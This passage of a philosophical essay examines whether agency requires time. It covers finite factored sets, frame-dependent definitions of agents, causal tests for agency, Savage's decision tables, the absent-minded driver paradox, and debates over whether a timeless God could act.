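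This result is striking because it recovers an order from only two variables. *Finite Factored Sets* (2021), the transcript of a talk Garrabrant gave as a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares it with the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl's methods infer causal order from statistics on a given list of variables, but they need more than two. Garrabrant thinks that the choice of list already determines much of what is inferred, and that one should instead consider every question the possibilities allow, including whether the two variables have the same value.

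The inference fails if the sender's bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, even though the sender still acts first. The received bit is then also equally likely to be either, and each bit is independent of whether the two match. The argument now implies that each bit came strictly before the other, so no factorisation can fit the data. Garrabrant tells Filan that his theory, like Pearl's, treats probabilities such as one half as special coincidences. He has an idea for including them by adding symmetries to the factored set, but he isn't sure how this would affect the inference.

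The theory also has a gap for infinite sets. For example, one can tell whether an infinite sequence of bits contains finitely many 1s without looking at the first ten bits, or the first million. No single bit is needed, so no smallest set of factors determines the answer, and the question has no history. Garrabrant hopes that somebody will extend the theory to infinite sets and to continuous time, which physics would presumably need.

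### What "before" means here

The talk applies the definitions to the Game of Life, the grid of cells that Biehl also uses. Garrabrant takes the state of each cell on the starting board as a factor. A cell's state after one step depends on nine starting cells, so these are its history. After two steps, its history is 25 starting cells, including the original nine. The cell at step 1 is therefore before the same cell at step 2. Two cells that are far apart at step 1 have separate histories, so neither is before the other. Garrabrant compares histories to the past light cones of relativity, the regions of space and time from which something could have influenced an event. The defined order agrees well with ordinary time here, partly because he chose the cells of the starting board as the factors.

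In other cases, "before" has little to do with time. Suppose a symbol is either 0 or 1 and either blue or green, and its number and colour are independent factors. Call it "grue" if it is a green 0 or a blue 1. Colour is then strictly before grueness, because grueness depends on both factors and colour depends on only one. But the symbol does not get its colour at an earlier time than its grueness. Garrabrant welcomes this ordering because it gives a sense in which colour is a more natural concept than grueness. It is a problem for deriving time, however, because the theory's order of dependence includes both the order of events in time and the order in which concepts build on one another, and the theory provides no way to distinguish the two.

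### Does recovering time require agency?

If an order of dependence is enough, recovering it doesn't require agency. If the sender on the noisy line were a radioactive sample and the receiver a strip of film, the same statistics would support the same inference. Garrabrant even shows that one can define "before" from orthogonality alone, using independence where Cartesian frames used choice. One question is before another exactly when everything orthogonal to the second is also orthogonal to the first.

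Woodward's reason for removing agents from the theory of causation applies equally to independence. Someone sympathetic to Menzies and Price might object that independence is really a form of agency, since Garrabrant says that a factored set is a kind of theory of intervention, because one can imagine changing one factor while leaving the others alone. But the spring that came loose at random inside the barometer could also change one thing and leave the others alone, without any agent.

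This theory of order doesn't explain agents, however. Garrabrant told Filan that factored sets had left him "a little more confused" about how to define agents. He can define when one variable acts as part of a larger one, as a member acts through a team. Once we know what the team does, knowing what the member does reveals nothing more about the rest of the world. But this relation still holds if the member and the rest of the world swap places, and it applies to any variables, not just those that belong to agents. The talk lists a successor to Cartesian frames, built on factored sets, as future work.

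Before factored sets, he preferred to think of agency as a kind of time travel, in which the future affects the past through an agent's predictions. On this view, a person drives to the shop because of the meal she will eat later. The idea no longer makes much sense once factored sets provide an account of what really comes first. He now wonders whether an agent is something with two conflicting orders, one in which the meal comes before the drive and another, the order of physics, in which it comes after. He has "a vague hope" that a single factored set could contain both, because adding a condition to it can change the order of its questions.

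## The view that agency depends on how a system is described

Nothing in Garrabrant's tables marks one side as the chooser, so the modeller decides whether to call the person or the weather the agent. Outside mathematics, Daniel Dennett and David Abel similarly hold that whether a thermostat, a bacterium or a person is an agent depends partly on how an observer describes it.

### Dennett's three stances

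Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict what something, such as a thermostat in a cold room, will do. From the physical stance, an observer works out that a metal strip inside the thermostat will bend as it cools and close a circuit. From the design stance, the observer needs to know only that the manufacturer built the thermostat to turn on the heater below 20°C. From the intentional stance, the observer treats the thermostat as if it believed the room was too cold and wanted it warmer, and expects it to do whatever would warm the room.

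The intentional stance adds little for a thermostat, because all three methods give the same prediction, but it adds a great deal for a person. Nobody can calculate the motion of every particle in her body, but anyone who knows that she wants coffee and thinks the café is open can predict that she will probably go there. For Dennett, a system is an agent if treating it as one predicts its behaviour well.

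It is unclear what counts as predicting well. A rock on a slope moves much as if it wanted to reach the bottom, but an observer can predict its path in more detail from gravity. The intentional stance presumably has to be more useful than the observer's alternatives, and these vary between observers. A being that could calculate every particle's motion could predict people without attributing beliefs to them. Dennett still thought that beliefs are real patterns in people's behaviour, which exist whether or not anyone notices them.

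*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) develops a mathematical version of this approach. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see everything that matters. Roughly, a machine counts as an agent if one can consistently interpret its internal states as solving such a problem. Even a machine with no outputs can be interpreted as influencing hidden features of its surroundings, although it has no effect on its actual environment. A consistent description of something as an agent is therefore weak evidence that it affects its environment.

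### Four choices about a thermostat

Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that any measurement of a system's agency requires a reference frame, which is a set of choices about what counts as the system, the source of its actions, a goal and adaptation. They base this list on Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency.

The observer must first draw a boundary. The thermostat could be just the device on the wall or also include the heater. Abel and colleagues borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. The stick may belong with the person or with the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing.

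An agent must also be the source of its own actions. When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, the energy comes from the ball and its operator, even though one could describe falling as the wall's action. When a bird flaps its wings, the action comes from the bird. A thermostat is harder to classify, because it turns on the heater only after the room has cooled. Abel and colleagues think the answer depends entirely on which variables the observer includes in a causal model.

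Goals present a different difficulty because they are too easy to find. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20°C behaves like a device whose goal is to set it to 20°C. One could even say that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Researchers who try to infer goals from behaviour face a mathematical version of this problem. A goal that assigns zero value to every outcome makes every action optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour. Researchers exclude such goals by adding a principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, but the behaviour doesn't determine which principle to add.

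Finally, an agent must adapt. A working thermostat seems to adapt, because it turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when the room is warm. But it always follows the same rule, so an observer who counts only a change of rule as adaptation will conclude that it never adapts.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical, and leave a mathematical definition of reference frames and a proof that agency depends on them to future work. The argument also has a gap, because its conclusion concerns every system but its supporting claims concern only some or most systems. For example, they claim that in some cases the choice of variables determines whether a model contains an agent, and that many systems are adaptive in one frame but not in another. These claims are compatible with a thermostat being an agent in some frames and a person being an agent in every sensible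 frame. Abel and colleagues could reply that a judgement may require a frame even if every frame gives the same answer. That is true, but then the choice of frame would matter only in borderline cases.

### What changes with the boundary

For the claim about boundaries, Abel and colleagues rely on Jiang's *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019), which considers programs that learn to play video games. Programmers often shrink the picture on the screen before the learning part of the program receives it. One can treat the shrinking as part of the environment, so that the agent receives the small picture, or as part of the agent, so that it receives the large one. The program behaves identically in both cases, but the highest score an ideal agent could expect may differ, because the large picture contains details that the small one lacks.

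The best policy can change too. In a concrete version of one of Jiang's examples, a player enters one of two rooms, where a lamp lights up red or green. The player wins by pressing the button that matches the lamp's colour. The lamp is red 90% of the time in the first room and 60% of the time in the second. The player wears glasses that hide the lamp's colour.

If the glasses are part of the environment, the agent never receives the colour. Its best policy is to enter the first room and press red, which wins 90% of the time. If the glasses are part of the agent, the environment does supply the colour, and the best response to it is to press the matching button. This policy wins every time in both rooms, so the choice of room doesn't matter. Someone wearing the glasses who imitated an expert with this policy might therefore enter the second room, where pressing red wins only 60% of the time.

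Jiang also describes an extreme boundary under which the environment contains the results of all future random events from the start. The ideal agent then knows how every die will land before anyone throws it.

Even a mathematical guarantee can depend on the boundary. Suppose a learner has only one action, which gives a reward of 1 in half of all cases and 0 in the other half, and the learner's model predicts 0.5 in every case. The learner's average reward is 0.5 wherever the boundary is drawn. If the boundary hides the difference between the two kinds of case, a standard theorem guarantees an average of 0.5. If the boundary doesn't hide it, the theorem guarantees only −0.5, which is below the lowest possible reward.

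Jiang points out that the expected reward of any fixed policy is independent of the boundary, because one can estimate it by running the policy many times and averaging the results. For example, a player who wears the glasses, enters the first room and presses red wins 90% of the time wherever anyone draws the boundary. Every boundary he considers also has an agent on one side, so his results show that what is best for an agent depends on the boundary, but they do not show that whether an agent exists depends on it.

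### Agents as systems that would adapt

The claim about causal variables bears more directly on whether something is an agent. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm, for example, would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe and block it is not an agent, because it would be the same size even if the pipe were wider.

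Laurent Orseau and colleagues had proposed that a system is an agent if its actual behaviour is much shorter to describe when we assume that it pursues an objective. Kenton and colleagues object that this could include the rock, which does exactly what something trying to block the pipe would do. Their own definition avoids this by also considering what the rock would do in a different pipe.

A thermostat considered alone fails Kenton and colleagues' test. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still turn it on whenever the room was cold. But if the designers had known about the altered heater, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. The definition in *Interpreting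 systems as solving POMDPs* doesn't consider how a machine came to exist, so the same machine can be an agent under one definition and not the other.

In their definition, Kenton and colleagues assume causal relations and use them to identify agents. Menzies and Price propose the opposite order of explanation, in which they explain causes by what a free agent could achieve.

### A mouse with and without agency

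In Kenton and colleagues' simplest example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares. It heads left or right, but the ice may make it slip the opposite way, so it ends up where it was heading only 75% of the time. There is cheese in the right square 90% of the time and in the left square otherwise. The causal graph has three variables:

direction → position → cheese

Here "cheese" means whether the mouse gets any. If the mouse heads right, it may arrive there and find cheese, or slip left and find cheese there. Its chance of cheese is therefore 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%. Now suppose an experimenter changes the ice or the usual place of the cheese, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn about the change:

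| Mouse ends up where it was heading | Cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it heads right | Chance of cheese if it heads left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% |

A mouse that wants cheese will head right in the first and last cases and left in the others. It adapts to changes in what its actions achieve, so by this test its direction is an agent's decision. A further test identifies its goal. If the mouse's position had no effect on whether it got cheese, the mouse would stop responding to changes in the ice, so it cares about its position only as a means to the cheese.

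The result depends on which variables the model includes. Suppose a researcher who is interested only in ice records the mouse's direction and the scratches its claws make as it sets off. Changing how the ice scratches would give the mouse no reason to head the other way, so the test finds no decision and no goal. Other choices of variables preserve the agent but change what it seems to choose or want:

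| Variables in the model | What the test finds |
|---|---|
| Direction, position, cheese | An agent that chooses a direction to get cheese |
| Direction, position | An agent that chooses a direction to reach a particular square |
| Position, cheese | An agent that chooses a position to get cheese |
| Direction, scratches | No agent |

The number of agents can also depend on how a system is described. Some learning programs have one component that chooses actions and another that predicts how much reward each action will bring. In a detailed model, these components are two agents with different goals, while in a coarser model the whole program is one agent. Kenton and colleagues consider both models accurate.

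Abel and colleagues think such cases show that one choice of variables can identify an agent and another can refute its presence. The mouse example supports a weaker conclusion, because the model with the scratches fails to reveal an agent but gives no evidence against one. Kenton and colleagues list the conditions under which their test will find a decision, and one is that the model includes the agent's goal or an intermediate step towards it. They also assume that there is a correct graph, prove that their method recovers it under certain conditions, and count it as a mistake when the method treats a human and a robot with the same goal as a single agent. They accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on the choice of variables, but none of the models in the table contradicts another.

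### Why a rock is not an agent

These examples show that time, an environment and channels are not enough for agency. A rock rolling down a hill has all three, since it moves over time through its surroundings and exchanges information with them. Bumps deflect it, so its path carries information about the slope, and the dents it leaves carry information about the rock. Someone could label the bumps as percepts and the dents as actions, assign rewards and treat the rock as the agent in Hutter's loop. Excluding the rock would take a further condition about goals or adaptation, and Abel and colleagues argue that any such condition requires a standard that the rock's behaviour doesn't supply.

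This view does not imply that an agent could exist without time, an environment or channels. Abel and colleagues assume that the systems they classify have inputs and outputs, and a frame has to include a boundary between the system and an environment. Kenton and colleagues' mouse needs a series of trials, and therefore time, to discover that the ice has changed. The view adds requirements to the textbook definition without removing any.

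### Systems that fix their own boundaries

A thermostat may be a misleading example, because nothing about it determines whether the heater is part of it. Living things seem different. A bacterium's membrane, for example, holds together the chemicals that keep repairing it. López-Díaz and Gershenson call such a system autonomous in *A Matter of Time*. An observer is free to draw a line around half a bacterium, but that line would miss a real division, because the half would not maintain itself. Drawing a line around the thermostat and heater together would not miss any such division.

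This greatly reduces the choice of boundaries, but some choice remains. A cell in a human body maintains itself, and so does the body, so an observer still has to specify a scale. López-Díaz and Gershenson accept this and call their framework "scale-explicit". The boundary that an organism maintains may also be the wrong one for explaining what it does. Bohr's stick does not help maintain its owner's body, but an explanation of how she finds her way in the dark may need to include it.

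Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, place the important boundary inside the system. They object that the intentional stance may predict what an agent will do without explaining how an act begins, and that its results depend on the kind of agency the observer assumes. They want a mechanism by which the system starts its own acts.

Their model has two levels. The lower level consists of continuous physical quantities, such as the strengths of connections between neurons. It includes the agent's body and its environment, which other agents may share. The upper level consists of equations that the functions computed by the neurons should satisfy.

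Suppose one network of neurons doubles a number and another adds 3. The upper level might require that the order of these operations not matter. But at first, starting from 1, adding and then doubling gives 8, while doubling and then adding gives 5. The difference of 3 is an error, and feedback adjusts the connections until it disappears. A separate law can then replace the upper level's equation with a different one, which creates a new error and starts new activity. Ohmura and colleagues identify this law with the "I" that initiates acts, and they present the model as a form of Clarke's agent causation.

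The model is a response to a well-known objection to the idea that minds influence brains. Most philosophers who discuss this assume that a person's mental state cannot change unless her brain changes. But if her brain state fixes her mental state at every moment, her mental state seems to have no influence of its own. In the model, the connections determine what each network does but not which equation the networks should satisfy, so the equation can change first and the connections change as a result.

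However, something physical has to store the equation. If the lower level includes this memory, it can describe the whole system, which leaves the upper level nothing to explain. Ohmura and colleagues distinguish the levels by whether they change in discrete steps, as the equations do, or continuously, as the physical quantities do. But a computer's discrete states are patterns in continuous voltages. The boundary between levels therefore seems to depend on the choice of variables, and the model was supposed to avoid that kind of dependence on description.

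The definition also seems too broad. A program that switched between two equations on a timer would apparently meet it, although the model is meant to capture the kind of agency that makes people responsible for their acts. Ohmura and colleagues concede that they have not fully explained how a system determines meaningful goals. They also leave aside how a system sets its boundary with its environment, so they don't answer Abel and colleagues' point about boundaries.

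### Relative or unreal?

Even if agency depends on a frame, it need not exist only in the observer's mind. Velocity, for example, depends on a frame. A passenger who walks forwards at 5 km/h on a train travelling at 100 km/h moves at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground. Both figures are correct, and neither depends on what anyone thinks.

*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defends a similar view. It defines agents relative to a choice of variables and time periods, but denies that this makes agency "an arbitrary observer effect", because those choices are part of specifying the system. Physicists have reached related conclusions. In *Agency under indefinite causality* (2025), a system can be an agent from its own perspective but not from another's. Carlo Rovelli holds that describing something as an agent means ignoring some of its physical links.

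Barandiaran and colleagues worry that an observer who draws an agent's boundary is another agent whose own boundary needs explaining. The comparison with velocity also helps with this worry, because a frame of reference doesn't have to belong to anyone. An empty train has a velocity relative to the ground. Similarly, a thermostat passes or fails Kenton and colleagues' test relative to a list of variables, even if no one has written the list.

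But velocity has features that agency may lack. Physicists can convert a velocity from one frame to another, and some facts, such as whether two trains collide, are the same in every frame. Something similar is true of the choice of boundaries and variables. A given player's chance of winning is the same for each of Jiang's boundaries, and Kenton and colleagues can predict that if a model omits a decision, the decision's immediate effects will look like decisions instead.

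There is no comparable rule for goals and adaptation. Two observers might agree on everything a thermostat does, and would do if someone altered the heater, but disagree about whether it adapts, because one of them counts only a change in the thermostat's rule as adaptation. Their disagreement seems to be about the word "adapt". People can similarly disagree about how high a hill must be to count as a mountain without doubting that the hill exists. Much of what Abel and colleagues call frame-dependence may be ordinary vagueness of this kind.

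Some frames for agency are also better than others. Abel and colleagues suggest that one could choose between them by how much they help to predict or explain, as Dennett's approach implies. Treating a rock as aiming to convince people that it is a rock yields no new predictions, while treating a person as wanting coffee yields many. In this respect agency is less relative than velocity, since no frame is best for measuring a train's speed.

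So frame-dependence is evidence against treating agency as basic, though it doesn't make agency unreal. If a thermostat's status as an agent varies with the frame, while the facts about what it does and would do stay the same, those facts are better candidates for being basic. Anyone who takes agents as basic, as Fuchs sometimes seems to, would have to say that some things are agents regardless of the frame, which is hard to defend without saying what an agent is.

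## Whether a choice can be made outside time

Hutter's description of an agent requires time steps, while Garrabrant lists an agent's options without mentioning time, as decision theorists had done long before him. Until recently, most Christian philosophers held that a God outside time chose to create the world. This is a stronger claim than the decision theorists made, because it might be possible to describe a choice without mentioning time even if nothing could make one without time.

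### Acts without dates

Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), describes a choice in terms of states, consequences and acts. A state is one way the world might be, as far as the person choosing knows. A consequence is anything that may happen to that person. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state, and choosing means picking one of the available acts. None of these definitions mentions time. Cartesian frames have the same form, with worlds in place of consequences.

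In Savage's example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth egg that may be rotten:

| Act | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | five-egg omelette |

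In the saucer row, the cook breaks the egg, looks at it and adds it to the bowl only if it is good. Savage can count these steps as one act because the table records only their outcome in each state.

Someone could treat a whole life in the same way, by choosing a single plan that covers every situation that might arise. Savage associated this idea with the proverb "look before you leap", but he thought that taking the proverb to its logical extreme would be ridiculous because the task is far beyond anyone's abilities. This objection concerns human limits, and his definition still allows a single act to cover eighty years.

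### From tree to table

Game theorists usually draw a series of choices as a tree. At each branching point, someone acts or chance intervenes, and each path from the root to a tip is a complete history. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, group the branching points that the decision-maker can't tell apart into "information sets". A strategy assigns one action to every information set, including those the decision-maker will never reach by following it.

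The tree can be turned into a table with a row for each strategy, a column for each way that chance might turn out, and the result in each cell. In the hidden-coin game, the agent can start by guessing heads, guessing tails or paying to look. She also needs a guess for when she sees heads and another for when she sees tails, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 strategies. Eight start with a blind guess, so what she would have guessed after looking doesn't affect the result, and they produce only two different rows. The four that start with looking produce four more, which gives the six rows of the earlier table.

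The table loses the order of the choices. If a diner picks one of two soups and one of two main courses, her strategies produce the same four different rows, one for each meal, whichever course she picks first. When there are other players, the order can matter a great deal. Suppose a shop owner threatens a price war if a rival opens next door:

| | Owner plans a price war | Owner plans to share the market |
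|---|---|---|
| Rival opens | both lose 1 | both earn 1 |
| Rival stays away | owner earns 3, rival earns 0 | owner earns 3, rival earns 0 |

If the owner plans a price war, the rival should stay away, and if the rival stays away, the owner loses nothing by planning one. In the table, neither has a reason to change. But in the tree, the owner would have to start the price war after the rival had opened, when sharing the market would leave the owner better off by 2. The rival therefore has good reason to doubt the threat.

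For one person acting alone, the lost order usually doesn't matter. Piccione and Rubinstein cite a well-known result about a person with perfect recall, who always remembers what she has observed and done. For her, a strategy is the best one to choose in advance exactly when she will never have a reason to abandon it later. She will do equally well whether she decides everything at the start or makes each decision when it arises.

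### When forgetting makes timing matter

Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in a red box, where it is worth £3, or a blue box, where it is worth £4. On Monday a woman learns which box it is in. She can take £2 and leave, or return on Friday and open one box, but by then she will have forgotten which box has the prize.

If she has to plan everything on Sunday, she should take the £2 when the prize is in the red box, and otherwise return and open the blue box. This earns an average of £3. But if she learns on Monday that the prize is in the red box, she would rather return on Friday and open it. If she could wait until Monday to decide which box to open, and then remember her decision but not the reason for it, she would earn an average of £3.50.

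The value of her best plan therefore depends on when she can make Friday's decision, which neither the tree nor the table specifies. Piccione and Rubinstein discuss a problem with the same structure, and the economist Pierpaolo Battigalli questions whether someone in this position could change the later choice. In a reply to their critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein compare someone in this position to an officer who can see the enemy but can't describe the enemy's position to the artillery. The officer may still be able to tell the artillery whether to fire.

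### The absent-minded driver

In the best-known example from Piccione and Rubinstein, a man in a bar plans his late-night drive home. The first exit from the motorway leads to a disastrous area and is worth 0. The second leads to his home and is worth 4. If he passes both, he has to spend the night in a motel, which is worth 1. The two exits look the same to him, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

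If he has to do the same thing at every junction, he should plan to continue, because exiting pays 0 and continuing pays 1. But when he reaches a junction, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting now seems equally likely to pay 0 or 4, an average of 2, so he wants to exit. But if he is someone who exits at junctions, he can't have passed one already. He must be at the first junction, where he should continue, so his reasoning goes in a circle.

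He can do better by leaving the decision to chance. Suppose he continues with probability p at each junction. His chance of getting home is p(1 − p) and his chance of ending up in the motel is p², so the plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The expected payoff is highest when p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. In 900 such trips, the driver would take the first exit, get home and stay in the motel about 300, 200 and 400 times respectively. The total payoff would be about 200 × 4 + 400 × 1 = 1,200, or 4/3 per trip.

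When he reaches a junction, he may reconsider. In those 900 trips, he arrives at the first junction 900 times and at the second 600 times, so 60% of his arrivals are at the first. If he is there now, the rest of the trip is worth 4p − 3p², as before. If he is at the second junction, it is worth 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. His expected payoff is therefore

0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p².

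This reaches its maximum of 1.8 when p = 1/3, compared with 1.6 if he keeps to his plan. Yet his preferences haven't changed, and he always knew that he would reach a junction.

The new advice is bad as a general rule. A driver who always continued with probability 1/3 would average only 1 per trip. His beliefs would also change, because 75% of his arrivals would now be at the first junction, and recalculating with those beliefs would give p = 1/2. Recalculating would leave his plan unchanged only if p = 4/9, and that plan averages only about 1.19 per trip.

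### Who controls the other junction?

Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), deny that there is any paradox. They argue that a driver at one junction controls only what he does there, and should treat his behaviour at the other junction as given, even though he knows that the same reasoning is right at both.

Suppose he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other junction. If he exits now, he gets 4 only if he is at the second junction, so exiting is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If he continues from the first junction, he gets 2 on average, because at the second he exits a third of the time for 4 and otherwise gets 1. If he continues from the second, he gets 1. Continuing is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. Exiting and continuing are equally good, so he has no reason to abandon his plan.

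The recalculation goes wrong because the 60% figure assumes that the driver followed the old plan at any earlier junction, while the payoffs assume that he will follow the new plan at any later one. He assumes that changing his mind now settles what he will do next, but overlooks that the same reasoning would already have changed his mind at the first junction.

Piccione and Rubinstein accept this as one possible way to model the driver, but not as the only one. They ask why he should regard a change of mind as a single event that gives no evidence of how he will act in identical circumstances later. The question is reasonable, since he has no information that would lead him to act differently at the next junction. But Aumann, Hart and Perry can reply that predicting one's later behaviour is different from controlling it.

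Their solution also depends on how the driver forms his beliefs. Instead of counting arrivals, he could take the probability of each kind of trip and divide it equally between the junctions on that trip. He would then have a 2/3 chance of being at the first junction. Continuing would be worth about 1.67 and exiting about 1.33, so he would want to abandon his plan and always continue.

Piccione and Rubinstein think this way of forming beliefs is reasonable, but they show that someone can exploit it. Suppose a fair coin determines whether a trip has one junction or two, and the driver always continues. At every junction, he would think he had a 50% chance of being on the short trip. He would therefore accept a bet that paid him $1.10 on a short trip and cost him $1 on a long one. But on a long trip he would accept the bet twice and lose $2, so he would lose an average of 45 cents per trip.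 This favours counting arrivals, which Aumann, Hart and Perry need.

Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, attributes the paradox to the model rather than to the driver. He replaces the driver with two agents who are equally likely to act first, each of whom takes the other's behaviour as given. Their only symmetric solution is again to continue with probability 2/3. In another solution, one agent always exits and the other always continues, which gives an average payoff of 2. The driver can't achieve this because he can't take different roles at the two junctions. Piccione and Rubinstein conclude that the two-agent game doesn't describe his situation.

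The best plan also does not always survive under the rule that Aumann, Hart and Perry recommend. Board's *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* constructs a counterexample by changing what the driver can tell about his location. In variants of this kind, he might recognize the first junction when he reaches it but be unsure which junction he is at when he reaches the second.

### An agent who doesn't know where it is

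The driver's difficulty at the junction also shows a limit of Savage's tables. Suppose the driver can't randomize and tries to write a table there:

| | He is at the first junction | He is at the second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Always exit | 0 | 4 |
| Always continue | 1 | 1 |

The cell with the 4 describes something impossible, because a driver who always exits never reaches the second junction. In Savage's theory, the state can't depend on the act, but Piccione and Rubinstein point out that being at the second junction depends on what the driver does at the first. The driver doesn't have this problem in the bar, where he is choosing a plan for the whole trip and doesn't need to know his present location on the road.

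The best plan doesn't depend on the junctions coming one after the other. According to Piccione and Rubinstein, the mathematician John Isbell treated a forgetful decision-maker as an organisation that gives the same instructions to several people. Suppose two clerks in separate rooms press "exit" or "continue" at the same moment. The result is worth 0 if clerk A exits, 4 if A continues and B exits, and 1 if both continue. Neither clerk knows whether they are A or B. The best instruction to give both is still to continue with probability 2/3, because the formula is the same.

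The clerks, however, have no reason to revise their instruction. Both always act, so a clerk learns nothing from having to press a button, and recalculating the value of a common instruction gives the same formula. The driver's problem arises because whether he faces the second choice depends on how he made the first. He also doesn't know which of the two choices he is facing. This problem can arise for an agent in time but not for someone who chooses a complete plan from outside the sequence.

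The mathematics therefore doesn't require a choice to have a date. But it doesn't show that anyone could choose outside time, since the man in the bar chooses his plan before he drives and the clerks press their buttons at a particular moment.

### Pike's argument against timeless action

God, as traditionally understood in Christianity, is a possible example of a chooser outside time. In the sixth century, the philosopher Boethius defined eternity as the complete possession, all at once, of a life without limits. A God who is eternal in this sense has no past or future and doesn't experience one event after another.

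Nelson Pike argued in *God and Timelessness* (1970) that a timeless individual could not produce anything. William Lane Craig sets out the reasoning in *The Eternal Present and Stump-Kretzmann Eternity* (1999). Suppose God creates a lake that comes into existence on Tuesday. God then seems to create it on Tuesday, so the act has a date. Unless an agent's acts can be separated from the agent, God must also exist on Tuesday and therefore be in time. The argument applies only to the creation of objects in time. Craig thinks it is easy to imagine a timeless being that timelessly produces timeless objects.

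"God creates the lake on Tuesday" is ambiguous, however. It can mean that the act of creating happens on Tuesday, or that God brings about a lake that begins to exist on Tuesday. A woman who sets her alarm on Monday night causes it to ring on Tuesday morning, but she doesn't act on Tuesday. Thomas Aquinas likewise held that a created thing begins at the time God has appointed from all eternity.

When a woman sets an alarm at night and it rings in the morning, the cause and its effect happen at different times. Her act leads to the ringing because the clock runs through the night. Nothing similar could connect a timeless will to its effect, because no time passes between them. The example therefore doesn't show that a cause can be outside time.

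Another suggestion is that creation is outside time because it takes no time. *Timelessness and Divine Action*, a chapter by Craig, explains that an act with no duration can still have a date, and so be in time. A runner, for example, crosses the finishing line in an instant, but does so at 3.15 in the afternoon.

Craig nevertheless thinks Pike claims too much. A timeless God might have the power to create a world in time even if using that power would make God temporal. Pike overlooks this possibility because he assumes that anything timeless must be timeless by nature. Craig himself holds that God is timeless without creation and temporal with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eternity in Christian Thought* objects that entering time seems to require an earlier state of not being in time, and nothing is earlier than the beginning of time.

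Even if Pike is right about creating a lake, his argument doesn't rule out every timeless choice. A timeless being might decide not to create anything in time. That decision would have no dated effects, so we couldn't date the act by its effects.

### Simultaneity between eternity and time

In a 1981 article, Eleonore Stump and Norman Kretzmann defended timeless action by proposing a special kind of simultaneity. The ordinary kind leads to absurd results, because two things that are simultaneous with a third are simultaneous with each other. Anthony Kenny pointed out that if his typing and the great fire of Rome are both simultaneous with the whole of eternity, then he is typing while Rome burns.

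Stump and Kretzmann's relation doesn't have this property. Stump and Kretzmann (1992), in *Eternity, Awareness, and Action*, restate their original definition, which has three conditions:

- One of the two things is eternal and the other is temporal.
- For some observer in eternity, both are present, the eternal thing eternally and the temporal thing as something observed to be temporally present.
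- For some observer in time, both are present, the temporal thing temporally and the eternal thing as something observed to be eternally present.

Stump and Kretzmann call this ET-simultaneity, for "eternal-temporal". God's life can be ET-simultaneous with both the fire and the typing, but the fire and the typing can't be ET-simultaneous with each other, because both are temporal. They compare eternity and time to two parallel lines, with eternity above and time below, on which light represents being present. From within time, a dot of light moves along the lower line while the whole upper line is lit. From eternity, the whole lower line is lit at once as well.

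If the definition works, it offers an answer to Pike. God's act is in the eternal present and the lake begins on Tuesday, but the two are together in a sense that allows the act to cause the lake, so the act doesn't need a date.

William Hasker objected that only a temporal being can be directly aware of temporal things. Stump and Kretzmann reply that most theists believe God is directly aware of things in space without being in space, so they can hardly insist that a being must share a thing's way of existing to be directly aware of it. They also revise the definition to avoid the impression that God merely watches the world from a distance. The new version drops the mention of observers and requires that someone in eternity and someone in time could each be directly aware of both things and have direct causal relations with them.

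This revision weakens the answer to Pike. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, ET-simultaneity was meant to show how something eternal could cause something temporal. If the definition already includes causal relations between the two, it can't explain how such relations are possible. Pike denies that they are possible, so he can say that nothing satisfies the definition.

Stump and Kretzmann also try to make timeless action easier to imagine with a story about Aleph, a one-dimensional world whose inhabitants live in a line. They use "here" for the midpoint of the line, so only one of them can be here at a time. Monica, a three-dimensional woman who can see the whole line, tells an inhabitant named Nabal that all of them are here with her. Nabal takes this for a contradiction, and Stump and Kretzmann think that critics of timelessness make the same mistake.

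Craig objects to the comparison because Monica has a position along Nabal's single dimension. She is off the line only because of her positions in the other two. By analogy, a being with an extra dimension of time would still have a date in ours. The story is a fair warning against treating whatever we can't imagine as impossible, but it doesn't describe anyone who acts on a dimension without having a position in it.

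### Craig on duration and the present

Craig mainly objects to the idea of an eternal present. Stump and Kretzmann say that God's life has an infinite duration that cannot be divided into parts, even in thought. Craig replies that anything extended must contain at least two distinct points, and that without them eternity resembles a single point.

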